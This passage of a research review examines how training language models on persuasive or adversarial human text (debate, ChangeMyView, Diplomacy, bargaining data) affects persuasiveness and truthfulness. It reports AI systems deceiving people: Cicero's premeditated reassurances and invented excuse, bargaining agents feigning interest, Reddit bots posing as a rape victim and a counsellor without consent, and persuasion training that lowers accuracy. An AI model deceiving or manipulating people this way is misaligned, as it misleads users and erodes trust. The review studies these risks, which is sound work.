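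In the "evil persona" result, the model went from defending true claims to users who doubted them 91% of the time to doing so 6% of the time. This drop alone doesn't show whether the model argued against the facts or just agreed with the user. Chang and colleagues take it as a sign that the model was trying to make users believe falsehoods. They may be right, since the model also began promoting most of the harmful claims.

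Persuasion training did not have this effect. The model defended true claims slightly more often than before, but it also defended many more conspiracy theories. This is roughly what the sceptics predict about human arguments, except that the model had not been assigned the claims it defended.

#### How far one small model can take us

The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is, because Chang and colleagues trained one small model on one persuasion dataset with one random seed. Each category has 100 claims, so the rise from 0% to 4% comes from four replies. A rough calculation that treats the replies as independent suggests that chance could easily produce this rise or the one from 25% to 33%, but that the rise on conspiracy theories is far too large for chance to explain.

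A language model assigned the labels. In the original benchmark, such labels matched the majority view of three researchers 84% of the time, and 77% of the time on plainly harmful claims. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rate on harmful claims varied from 56% to 65% depending on which model did the labelling. Chang and colleagues changed the benchmark considerably and did not check the new labels against human judgement. A consistent bias in the labels would affect the original and fine-tuned models alike, so it probably doesn't explain the result on conspiracy theories.

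A more serious problem is that the team did not fine-tune a copy of the model on balanced essays about the same topics. Further training of any kind can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so without that comparison we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the persuasive text itself.

The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding patterns associated with evil, sycophancy or hallucination to its internal activity as it wrote. The model took on these traits but did not consistently show more persuasive intent. Even a pattern taken from examples of persuasion attempts made little difference. Only fine-tuning reliably produced the behaviour in this model.

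### Persuasion training after conspiracy texts

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could change people's minds, which Chang and colleagues did not do. It used the same Anthropic dataset and a similarly small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The team started from a version of Llama that another developer had altered to refuse fewer requests. They first fine-tuned it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, training it to write each page's text from its title. During this stage they instructed the model to be "helpful, truthful and honest", so it learned to produce conspiracy theories in response to a request for honesty. The team needed this stage because the altered model still refused to make texts more persuasive, which it agreed to do after the conspiracy training.

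The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's dataset of claims and persuasive arguments. Dalmiere and colleagues don't mention removing the deceptive arguments, which came from models that were allowed to invent facts. If those arguments stayed in, they made up about 22% of the text, a larger share than people wrote.

The third stage was identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO. The team paired arguments for the same claim whose scores differed by more than two points and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The loss for each pair was

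(log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2τ))²

Here x is the claim, y_w and y_l are the winning and losing arguments, and π_θ and π_ref are again the model's probabilities now and before this stage. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two logarithms equals 1/(2τ). When τ is 0.5, one of the values the team tried, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's should rise by a factor of about 2.7, and training should push it no further. Arnesen and colleagues set a larger target where the judge saw a larger difference, but here every pair had the same target.

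The researchers then recruited 835 people in the United States and divided them into five groups. Each person read short texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and gave an opinion before and after each one. The language models adapted their texts to the reader's age, politics, values and other details.

| Source of the texts | Average change in opinion |
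|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after conspiracy and persuasion training | 0.178 |
| Llama after all three stages | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasion training added 0.30 standard deviations to the effect of conspiracy training alone (p = 0.006). Preference optimisation added only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. The gain from persuasion training was largest among people who began with low support for the claims and almost disappeared among those who already agreed.

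The preference stage may have failed because its data were noisy. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) describes the dataset as 3,939 rows, each recording one reader's opinion before and after one argument. The team built the preference pairs from these rows, so an argument could win because its reader was easy to persuade. The model had also seen the same arguments in the second stage. If the preference stage had worked, it might have made the model less honest, since the deceptive arguments persuaded readers best and would probably have won more than their share of pairs.

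Some of the gain from persuasion training could come from learning the right format. The conspiracy stage taught the model to write like a web page, and the next stage taught it to write a short essay defending a claim, which was the task in the experiment. Dalmiere and colleagues conclude that persuasiveness can be trained separately from a model's ideological biases. But all their persuasion-trained models had gone through conspiracy training first, so the experiment can't separate persuasiveness from bias.

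GPT-4's personalised texts persuaded people no more than the neutral texts, which each stated the claim in one sentence, such as "The penny should stay in circulation." Earlier studies had found GPT-4 quite persuasive, and the team could not explain the difference. The study was not preregistered.

Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They used another language model to choose between training settings, and told it to judge only whether the text was coherent and ignore whether it was true. They tested the persuasion-trained models on inputs that included "Earth is flat" and "The moon is made of cheese", with instructions to make every statement more persuasive regardless of truth. We can't tell whether the trained model persuaded people with better arguments or with more made-up claims, although *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that methods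 which made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### Larger collections of human arguments

Other datasets contain far more human writing. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. *Change My View?* (2026) uses a collection of 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments. Commenters pick which posts to answer, but the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the post, so some may be defending views they don't hold. A delta shows only that a comment persuaded one person, and false arguments can also persuade people.

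Debate websites are another source. *Persuasive Natural Language Generation* (2021) lists args.me, a collection of 387,606 arguments from four such sites. The paper also lists conversations in which paid workers tried to persuade each other to give to charity.

The largest collections come from American school and college debating. *DebateSum* (Roush and Balaji, 2020) contains 187,386 pieces of evidence that students compiled, and *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) is much larger. Each piece, known as a card, contains a passage from a publication. The student adds a one-line summary called a tag, underlines the useful parts and highlights the words to read aloud. Roush and colleagues describe the tags as biased and say that debaters often write the tag first, then look for evidence to fit it.

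A card clearly records selective quotation, since it preserves the words the debater skipped as well as the ones they read out. A trainer could use cards to teach a model either to quote selectively or to notice when someone else does. Roush and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models only on summarising. They have also had a language model rate 85,600 cards on qualities such as the author's credibility and how well the evidence supports the claim. These ratings could help a trainer select the fairer cards, but nobody has checked them against human experts on a large scale.

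#### A model trained on winning comments

For *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich fine-tuned GPT-4o on human arguments alone, using ChangeMyView comments that had earned a delta. They secretly posted its replies on the forum, along with replies from models without this training. For each post, a model wrote 16 candidate replies and another model picked the best.

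The fine-tuned model earned a delta for 9% of its comments, compared with 17% for models that weren't fine-tuned but were given the same information, and 3% for human commenters. Fine-tuning on the most successful human comments therefore seems to have made GPT-4o less persuasive, perhaps because it was already more persuasive than the people it imitated. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the 17% came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The results also cover only 478 posts across all the conditions.

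The researchers did not report how truthful the comments were, but some contained obvious falsehoods. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the forum's moderators found that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's users had not agreed to take part. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and 404 Media reported that the team had decided not to publish its results.

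These false identities suggest a problem with training on human arguments that is separate from assigned sides. When a nurse truthfully writes "I've worked night shifts for ten years", a model that learns to open its arguments the same way makes a false claim. This can happen even if every comment in the training data was sincere, so removing false statements from the data would not prevent it. Counting invented experiences in comments from the models with and without fine-tuning would have shown whether imitating people made the problem worse, but the Zurich researchers' write-up contains no such count.

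#### Human topics without human arguments

Other teams use collections of human arguments mainly as a source of topics. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) turned datasets of human persuasion into practice environments. They used reinforcement learning to train models to change a listener's beliefs, and even small models became much more persuasive. *ToMAP* (2025) trained a persuader on ChangeMyView topics and tested it on claims from Anthropic's dataset and args.me. Both projects rewarded persuasion and did not train models to copy the human arguments.

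No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on any of these human collections and then measured whether it became more or less truthful. The closest is *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which scored the factual accuracy of small models before and after training them to debate. It first fine-tuned them on arguments about 100 topics, written by GPT-4o rather than people. The models then debated 510 more topics, and DPO reinforced the speeches that scored best on a mixture of style, logic and factual accuracy. The finished models could also search the web during debates.

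For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of factual claims that an automatic checker could confirm rose from 47% to 73%. A combined score for facts and logic shows roughly where the improvement came from. Imitating GPT-4o raised the score from 0.45 to 0.54, DPO raised it to 0.59, and web search raised it to 0.70. Imitation probably helped because GPT-4o argued more carefully than the small model did.

The automatic checker's scores correlated only weakly (0.23) with human ratings of factual accuracy. But when three people with debating experience scored the speeches, their scores showed a similar improvement for this model, from 0.45 to 0.73. A debater could still score well on both measures by saying only true things and leaving out the decisive fact.

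## Training on conversations that changed political opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) is the largest study to measure persuasion and factual accuracy in the same conversations. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and several other universities tried two ways of making models more persuasive. Training models to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds made their claims more accurate but hardly made them more persuasive. Models became more persuasive and less accurate when a reward model picked the most persuasive reply at each turn.

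Language models wrote all the persuaders' text, so the study can't show what a model learns from human arguments. But it separates copying persuasive text from optimising for persuasion, and it also checks facts. The experiments on written arguments did not do both.

### The conversations

The researchers recruited adults in the UK for three online experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person rated a political proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, explained the rating, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about a harmless topic, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' final opinions after adjusting for their initial opinions.

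The prompt instructed the model to persuade the user of an assigned position, such as lifting the two-child limit on welfare benefits, without revealing that goal. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right. The study included 42,357 people. Its total of 76,977 participants counts some of them more than once because they joined more than one experiment.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and about two fifths of the effect of talking remained a month later.

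### Two ways to use a successful conversation

The team built its imitation data from the first experiment. It dropped conversations with six weak models, then predicted each remaining person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue, and details such as age, education and party. It kept the quarter of conversations in which people ended furthest above the prediction. If someone started at 40, was predicted to finish at 48 and finished at 70, the conversation scored 22.

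This produced 9,270 training conversations. The team used them for supervised fine-tuning of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B. It had already trained both to hold ordinary conversations, using 100,000 examples with refusals removed. GPT-4o wrote most of the text that the Llama models learned to imitate in this fine-tuning, probably about three quarters of it, judging by how many conversations each model in the first experiment held.

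Reward-model selection leaves the persuader unchanged. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o as the reward model, using 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, the second turn and so on, and trained the model to predict from each fragment how far the person's opinion would eventually move. The model also learned to predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which helped prevent overfitting.

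In the later experiments, the persuader wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. Khan and colleagues used the same best-of-N method for debaters, but this reward model was trained on changes in people's opinions.

Selecting the best candidate helps more when the candidates differ more. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Selection therefore helps little if the model writes nearly the same reply every time.

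Neither method checked whether anything was true.

### More accurate or more persuasive

The second experiment tested both methods on both Llama models, separately and together. The table shows the average effect of each.

| Measure | Imitation | Reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | +0.26 | +2.32 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | +0.42 | +1.15 |
| Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) | +4.89 | −2.22 |
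| Agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot" (points) | +1.24 | +3.28 |

Chance could easily explain the 0.26-point gain in persuasion (p = 0.23), but not the other changes. Selection raised the small model's effect from 5.9 points to 9.0, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People also felt they had learned more from the conversations that reward-model selection made less accurate.

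*Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, Beckwith's summary for the organisation that publishes Science, describes a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Many of the results fit that description, but not all. Among the models that the team had trained in the same way for conversation, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the third experiment, reward-model selection made models that companies had already trained as assistants 0.80 points more persuasive, while their share of accurate claims fell by only 0.30 percentage points, a drop well within the range of chance.

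Combining imitation and selection may have improved both persuasiveness and accuracy. The Llama models that used both methods were as persuasive as those that used selection alone. If the methods' effects on accuracy add up, these models would also have been nearly 3 percentage points more accurate than the untrained ones. Hackenburg and colleagues report testing for an interaction between the methods on persuasion but not on accuracy, so the accuracy gain is a guess.

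### How the researchers checked the claims

GPT-4o extracted every checkable claim from the models' messages, 466,769 in total, and added enough context for each to make sense by itself. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the team counted anything above 50 as accurate. The team calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation, then averaged those shares. Overall, 81% of claims counted as accurate.

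Two professional fact-checkers rated the accuracy of 198 messages to test this procedure. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's, higher than the correlation between the two fact-checkers (0.67). All 198 messages came from GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show how well the procedure handled claims by the Llama models.

Comparisons between experiments are less reliable than comparisons within one. According to the supplement to the accepted manuscript of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate in the second experiment and 81% in the third, although both used the same list of issues. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 9 percentage points. The comparison of imitation and selection avoids this problem because it comes from a single experiment.

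Like other checks of individual claims, this one misses the selective quotation and omission that the New York students relied on when they had to defend wrong answers.

### Why imitation raised accuracy

The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o was more accurate than the Llama models trained to imitate it, but not much more persuasive. In the first experiment, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% for the large Llama and 69% for the small one. Its persuasive effect was 8.4 points, slightly below the large Llama's 8.7. Imitating GPT-4o could therefore make the large Llama more accurate, but not obviously more persuasive. The small Llama started at 5.2 points, so it had more room to improve. Imitation helped it slightly more than the large Llama in the second experiment, though the difference could be due to chance.

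Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could have done so by fine-tuning the same models on a random sample of GPT-4o's conversations, including those that failed to persuade. If accuracy had risen just as much, the persuasiveness of the selected conversations would not have caused the increase.

The selection may also have been too noisy to teach persuasion. The study's standard errors imply that people's final opinions typically landed about 16 points above or below what their initial opinions predicted, while the best and worst prompted strategies differed by only 3.3 points on average in the largest set of conversations. Most of the successful conversations must therefore have succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, or by luck. If the true persuasiveness of conversations varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, keeping the top quarter would raise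 the average by only about 0.3 points, even if the model copied them perfectly.

The reward model's training data was equally noisy, but it included failures as well as successes, so the model could learn what distinguished them. Imitation trains a model only on what successful persuaders wrote, and unsuccessful persuaders probably wrote most of the same things. The reward model could also be applied at every turn of a conversation.

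If this is right, then fine-tuning on persuasive human text should move a model's accuracy towards that of the writers. A weak model might improve by copying careful writers, while a model that already knows more than the writers might get worse. Imitation made these Llama models more accurate, but that is no reason to expect the same from training on arguments by people paid to defend wrong answers.

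### Packing in information

Hackenburg and colleagues tested an explanation for what makes a model persuasive. They randomly assigned each persuader one of eight prompts and counted its checkable claims, a measure they call information density. The table gives the results of the third experiment.

| Instruction to the model | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt (points) |
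|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.81 |
| Argue as in a political debate | 12.8 | +1.16 |
| Mix any of the strategies | 12.4 | +1.87 |
| Appeal to what others think | 12.0 | −0.91 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.80 |
| Be as persuasive as possible (basic prompt) | 4.3 | 0 |
| Listen first, then persuade | 2.4 | −3.47 |
| Appeal to the user's moral values | 2.1 | −1.82 |

Across all the experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The researchers estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions. Other factors clearly matter too, since the prompt to appeal to what others think produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded people less. The prompts also changed more than the number of claims. The prompt for facts and evidence, for example, included instructions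 to give information that the user was unlikely to know and to correct misconceptions.

Information density explains less of the gain from reward-model selection. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model may have favoured better-chosen facts or clearer replies, but the claim counts don't measure either.

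The prompt for facts and evidence also lowered accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this prompt, compared with 78% under the others. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so the number of false claims rose from at most about two to at least nine. Grok-3's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points under the same prompt. A model that has to keep producing new facts may run out of well-known ones and start guessing, although the researchers did not test this.

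*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also supports the link between information and persuasion. When researchers limited how much information an AI persuader could deliver, it lost its advantage over expert human persuaders. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to do better. If this pattern holds, a model that imitated the best human persuaders would probably learn to make many claims, whether or not it could get them right.

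Newer models already make more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion prompt with 60 of the same positions and counted 2.01, compared with 0.70 in the original study. The researchers think the newer model is the most obvious reason, but they did not run the old and new models side by side.

### Permission to make things up

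False claims could be the reason that some persuaders succeeded, or just a side effect of making so many claims. To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama to act as an unscrupulous canvasser and invent evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. Compared with the same model under the prompt for facts and evidence, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher and its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, though chance could explain the difference in persuasion.

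The researchers take this as some evidence that falsehoods were a by-product, but the evidence is weak because the instruction added so few false claims. Conversations under the prompt for facts and evidence contained about nine claims in that experiment, so an extra 2.51% is roughly one more false claim in every four or five conversations. At that rate, even a very effective lie could hardly change the average. Anthropic's earlier comparison of written arguments suggests the opposite, since the prompt that allowed deception was the most persuasive.

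The team's other test used every condition in the study. It fitted the equation

average opinion change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

In this equation, an extra accurate claim adds b points and an extra inaccurate one adds b + c, so c would be positive if inaccurate claims persuaded better. It was negative in all four sets of conversations, though not always significantly. In the third experiment, b was 0.31 and c was −0.30, so an extra accurate claim went with about a third of a point more persuasion and an extra inaccurate one with almost none. This is encouraging, but weak models both made more false claims and argued worse in general, which would make c negative even if people never noticed a falsehood.

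The answer may depend on whether arguing the assigned side requires falsehoods. Someone arguing about benefits or income tax can find plenty of true facts for either side, so inventing more may not help much. There is far less true evidence for a false conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When the model was allowed to lie, arguing against the theory did not consistently change beliefs more, on average, than arguing for it. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

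That result is closer to debate than anything in the UK study, because a debater with the wrong answer, like a model promoting a false theory, has to argue for something untrue. Political questions have no correct answer, so Hackenburg and colleagues could not measure a truth advantage, and their persuaders faced no opponent who could challenge an invented statistic.

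## Cicero, a model trained on human Diplomacy messages

In the board game Diplomacy, players make promises in private and then move their pieces, so researchers can compare what players said with what they did. Meta's Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), was a direct attempt to get honest behaviour from human-written adversarial text. Human players wrote all the messages it learned from, and some were lies. The team tried to make each message Cicero sent match the moves it was planning, and did not reward the language model for winning.

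### Promises that bind nobody

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. Each turn, players negotiate privately, one-to-one, then all submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can rarely take a defended region alone, but another player's unit can support the attack, so players need allies. Agreements aren't binding, so England can promise to support Germany's move into Sweden and then attack Germany instead.

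The team obtained records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in total. The team fine-tuned a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to predict each message from the board and the player's earlier conversations.

Cicero then played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The team told the opponents only afterwards that they had played an AI.

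### Teaching a model to say what it plans

A model that only imitated these messages would tend to lie wherever a human player would have lied. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore gave their model an extra input, called an intent, which consists of the moves the sender and recipient are expected to make. They trained it with the same imitation loss as Arnesen and colleagues' debater, but with the intent as input instead of the assigned side. During a game, a separate planning program supplies the intent.

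The records show which moves people made but not what they meant when they wrote each message. Suppose France promises to support England and then attacks. If the trainers label the promise with the attack, the model learns to write friendly promises when it plans to attack. To avoid this, the team trained another model to work out which moves a message implied, and tried to remove dishonest turns from that model's training data. According to the paper's supplement, they gave each turn a lie score,

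lie score = max over pairs of players of Σₘ P(m | next turn's board, this turn's messages)

where each m is a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". If a dialogue model thought that someone was likely to open the next turn with such a complaint, the score was high. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This method probably misses lies that the victim never noticed. Like keeping only the winning speeches from a debate, it may preserve the most successful deceptions.

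The filter applied only to the model that labelled the intents. The model that wrote Cicero's messages trained on nearly the whole collection, including the lies, but each lie was now labelled with the moves it promised. France's false promise of support became an example of what to write when planning to support England. In a test on 194 messages, the labels contained the right orders 97% of the time with the filter and 93% without it.

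This is a clever way to use dishonest text, because even a liar's message can teach a model how to put a plan into words. But the model learned to describe whatever plan it received. Cicero's messages could be honest because the planning program supplied the moves it had planned for the current turn, and a developer who supplied false plans could probably have made the same model write dishonest messages. Most of Cicero's honesty therefore came from the program around the model rather than from the human messages used in training.

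Cicero's messages usually matched its plans, but not always. Diplomacy experts judged that 93% of the model's messages fitted its plan in 126 test situations, compared with 83% for a version given the board but no intents. Several filters checked each message before Cicero sent it. One rejected messages that made the planned move seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 13 of the 20 that contradicted the plan.

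Another filter was designed to stop Cicero from telling players that it was about to attack them. When the choice of message mattered, the program wrote eight candidates, estimated how the recipient would react to each, and discarded the three that would hurt Cicero's prospects most. Withholding decisive information in this way is normal in Diplomacy, but a debater that did the same would not be using evidence honestly.

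### How true messages can mislead

Cicero's planner gave little weight to keeping promises. It chose the move a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a)

Here u(a) is the expected final score on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ(a) is the estimated probability that a human player would make that move after the same conversations. A promise makes the promised move more probable, which raises the second term. If the promised move is 100 times as probable as a betrayal, its second term is larger by 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero would then break the promise if doing so raised its expected score by more than about 1.4 percentage points, in a game where the average score is 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues also say that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over a whole game, so it could not take into account the later harm from losing an ally's trust.

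Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. No rule required it to correct promises based on an older plan. The planner also chose moves only for the current turn. A model that imitated people supplied the intended moves for later turns, so a promise about next year did not commit Cicero to anything.

Suppose Cicero, playing France, tells England that it will leave the English Channel. This is true when Cicero writes it. Germany then offers to help attack England, the planner rates the attack higher, and Cicero drops the withdrawal. Warning England would spoil the attack, so the filter is likely to reject any message that does so. Cicero also promises England help in Norway next year, because human players in its position often make such offers. Each message matched the plan or the predicted moves at the time,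 but England has still been misled about what France will do.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had controlled the dialogue so that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." In December 2022, members of the team answered questions on Reddit under the name MetaAI_Official. They said that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed, because its plans might change, but that it did not intentionally lie. Andrew Goff, a professional Diplomacy player on the team, wrote that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident. Mike Lewis, another member, had earlier described Cicero on Twitter as "designed to never intentionally backstab", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*.

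Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the game transcripts in *AI Deception* (2023) and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend them if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In another case, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England.

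Cicero also attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to fight. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to betray it first. The intents covered only moves, so the program could not check that explanation against the reasons for the attack. In another game, Cicero stopped responding for ten minutes because its servers had failed. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The team had blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", to prevent such inventions, but this one got through. Like the identities that AI persuaders invented on Reddit, the excuse may have been true when a person first wrote it.

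Meta's explanation that Cicero changed its plans fits the broken agreements but not the North Sea case, where Cicero planned the attack before it reassured England. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, so they don't need to show that Cicero wanted to deceive anyone.

The system's design suggests that the deception was less deliberate, although nobody has tested this. When the language model wrote to England, it had access to all of Cicero's conversations, including the plot with Germany. People who have just agreed to attack England usually reassure England, so a model imitating them would do the same. A promise to help if someone invades is also hard to express as a list of moves for this turn, so the intents might not have prevented it. If this is right, Cicero learned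 the deception from the human messages, and the honesty controls missed it because they covered only part of what a message can promise.

### Cicero compared with human players

Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero could deceive people, but not how often it did. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero playing the other powers. The players knew they were facing a bot. Cicero won 20 of the games.

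The researchers used a program to translate messages into moves. They counted a commitment as broken when a player agreed to a move and didn't make it. To measure persuasion, they recorded each player's plan before the negotiation. An attempt to persuade succeeded if the recipient made a suggested move that had not been in the recipient's plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
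|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Per message, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. It was also about half as successful at persuading them. But it wrote nearly twice as many messages per game as a human player. In total, each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game, compared with about 1.4 for each person.

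These counts are rough. Only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed about 29% of the real ones. It also looked only for specific moves, so it could not detect a false offer of alliance. Reassurances like the one in the North Sea case might not have counted either. But the definition includes honest changes of plan.

Players had the opposite impression, but their judgments were not reliable. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet they spotted only 5 of the 45 messages that other people had labelled as lies when sending them. People also lied more to Cicero, labelling 5.3% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people.

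In *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Goff told Vice that Cicero played better when it didn't lie, and that the language model had to overcome the amount of lying in its training data. The published experiments give little support to the first claim. In simulated games against six agents that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0%, while a version without intents or message filters scored 35.5%. The team thinks the second version did well mainly because it sent more messages, and warns that such opponents are a poor test of dialogue.

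Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. The copies sent normal messages in some games, messages only about moves in others, and random messages from old games in still others. The best setting gained only about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, whereas playing France instead of an average power gained 2.8. Cicero's victories therefore seem to come mostly from its tactics, and they don't show that honesty helps it win. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, went further in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), saying of Cicero's messages, "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." His remark is hard to reconcile with how few broken commitments the study found.

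### How often people lie, and what a filter can catch

Researchers can estimate how often people lie in Diplomacy messages from a smaller collection, described in *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). It covers 12 games in which players marked each message they sent as truthful or a lie. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues count 842 lies among 17,289 messages, or about 5%. When they sorted the lies by keyword, 286 concerned moves and only 24 fell under withholding information, perhaps because players seldom think of an omission as a lie.

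A trainer with these labels could remove every marked lie and keep 95% of the text. Meta's 12.9 million messages had no such labels. If people lied at the same rate in those games, the collection would contain roughly 600,000 lies. Filtering by Cicero's lie score removed 5% of turns, but more than 5% of turns could contain a lie because a player can send many messages in a turn. If each message had an independent 5% chance of being a lie, about 40% of ten-message turns would contain at least one. Real lies probably cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but removing 5% of turns would still leave many lies in the data.

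More recent detectors would not solve this. Wongkamjan and colleagues built one that uses Cicero's estimates of future scores to find offers that look too good to be true. On 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, it caught 19 lies and flagged one true message. Removing everything it flagged would lower the share of lies from 8% to 6.2%. Llama 3 caught about 44 of the lies but flagged 412 true messages. Removing everything it flagged would discard nearly half of the messages, and 6.6% of the rest would still be lies.

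Even a perfect filter would keep the true messages that players send to win someone's trust before a betrayal. It would also leave few examples of how to talk honestly to a player one is about to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues found that hostile intents sometimes took the language model outside its training data, because people planning an attack rarely say so. Debate transcripts would have the same problem, since a trainer could delete the false statements but would find few debaters openly conceding the decisive point against their side.

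### Rewarding the words themselves

Cicero's planner learned partly through self-play, in games without messages. Bakhtin and colleagues note that self-play in earlier work had produced language that people could not understand, even though the agents did well at their tasks. They cite, among other studies, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues, which trained a bargaining model on human text and then rewarded it for getting a good deal.

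The human text came from 5,808 negotiations between paid online workers. In each negotiation, two people had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each had a private list of what the items were worth to them. The researchers first trained a model to imitate these conversations. The model then bargained with a fixed copy of itself. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for the total value of the items it obtained, whether or not its statements were true.

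Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which their models pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up as if making a concession. Nobody had programmed this tactic. The pretence is easy to verify because the model's input listed the item as worthless. But the researchers only gave examples and did not compare how often the human bargainers, the imitation model and the rewarded model did this. People use the same trick when they haggle, so the model may have copied it from them, and the reward would then have favoured it whenever it led to a better deal.

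## Fine-tuning on false answers, and whether the dishonesty spreads

Half of the speeches in a two-sided debate corpus defend wrong answers. A model that learns from them may mislead only in debates, or it may also become less honest elsewhere, such as when a customer asks whether a product is safe. No published study appears to have tested this with debate transcripts, but several teams have fine-tuned models on false answers to ordinary questions and checked how this affected the models' honesty.

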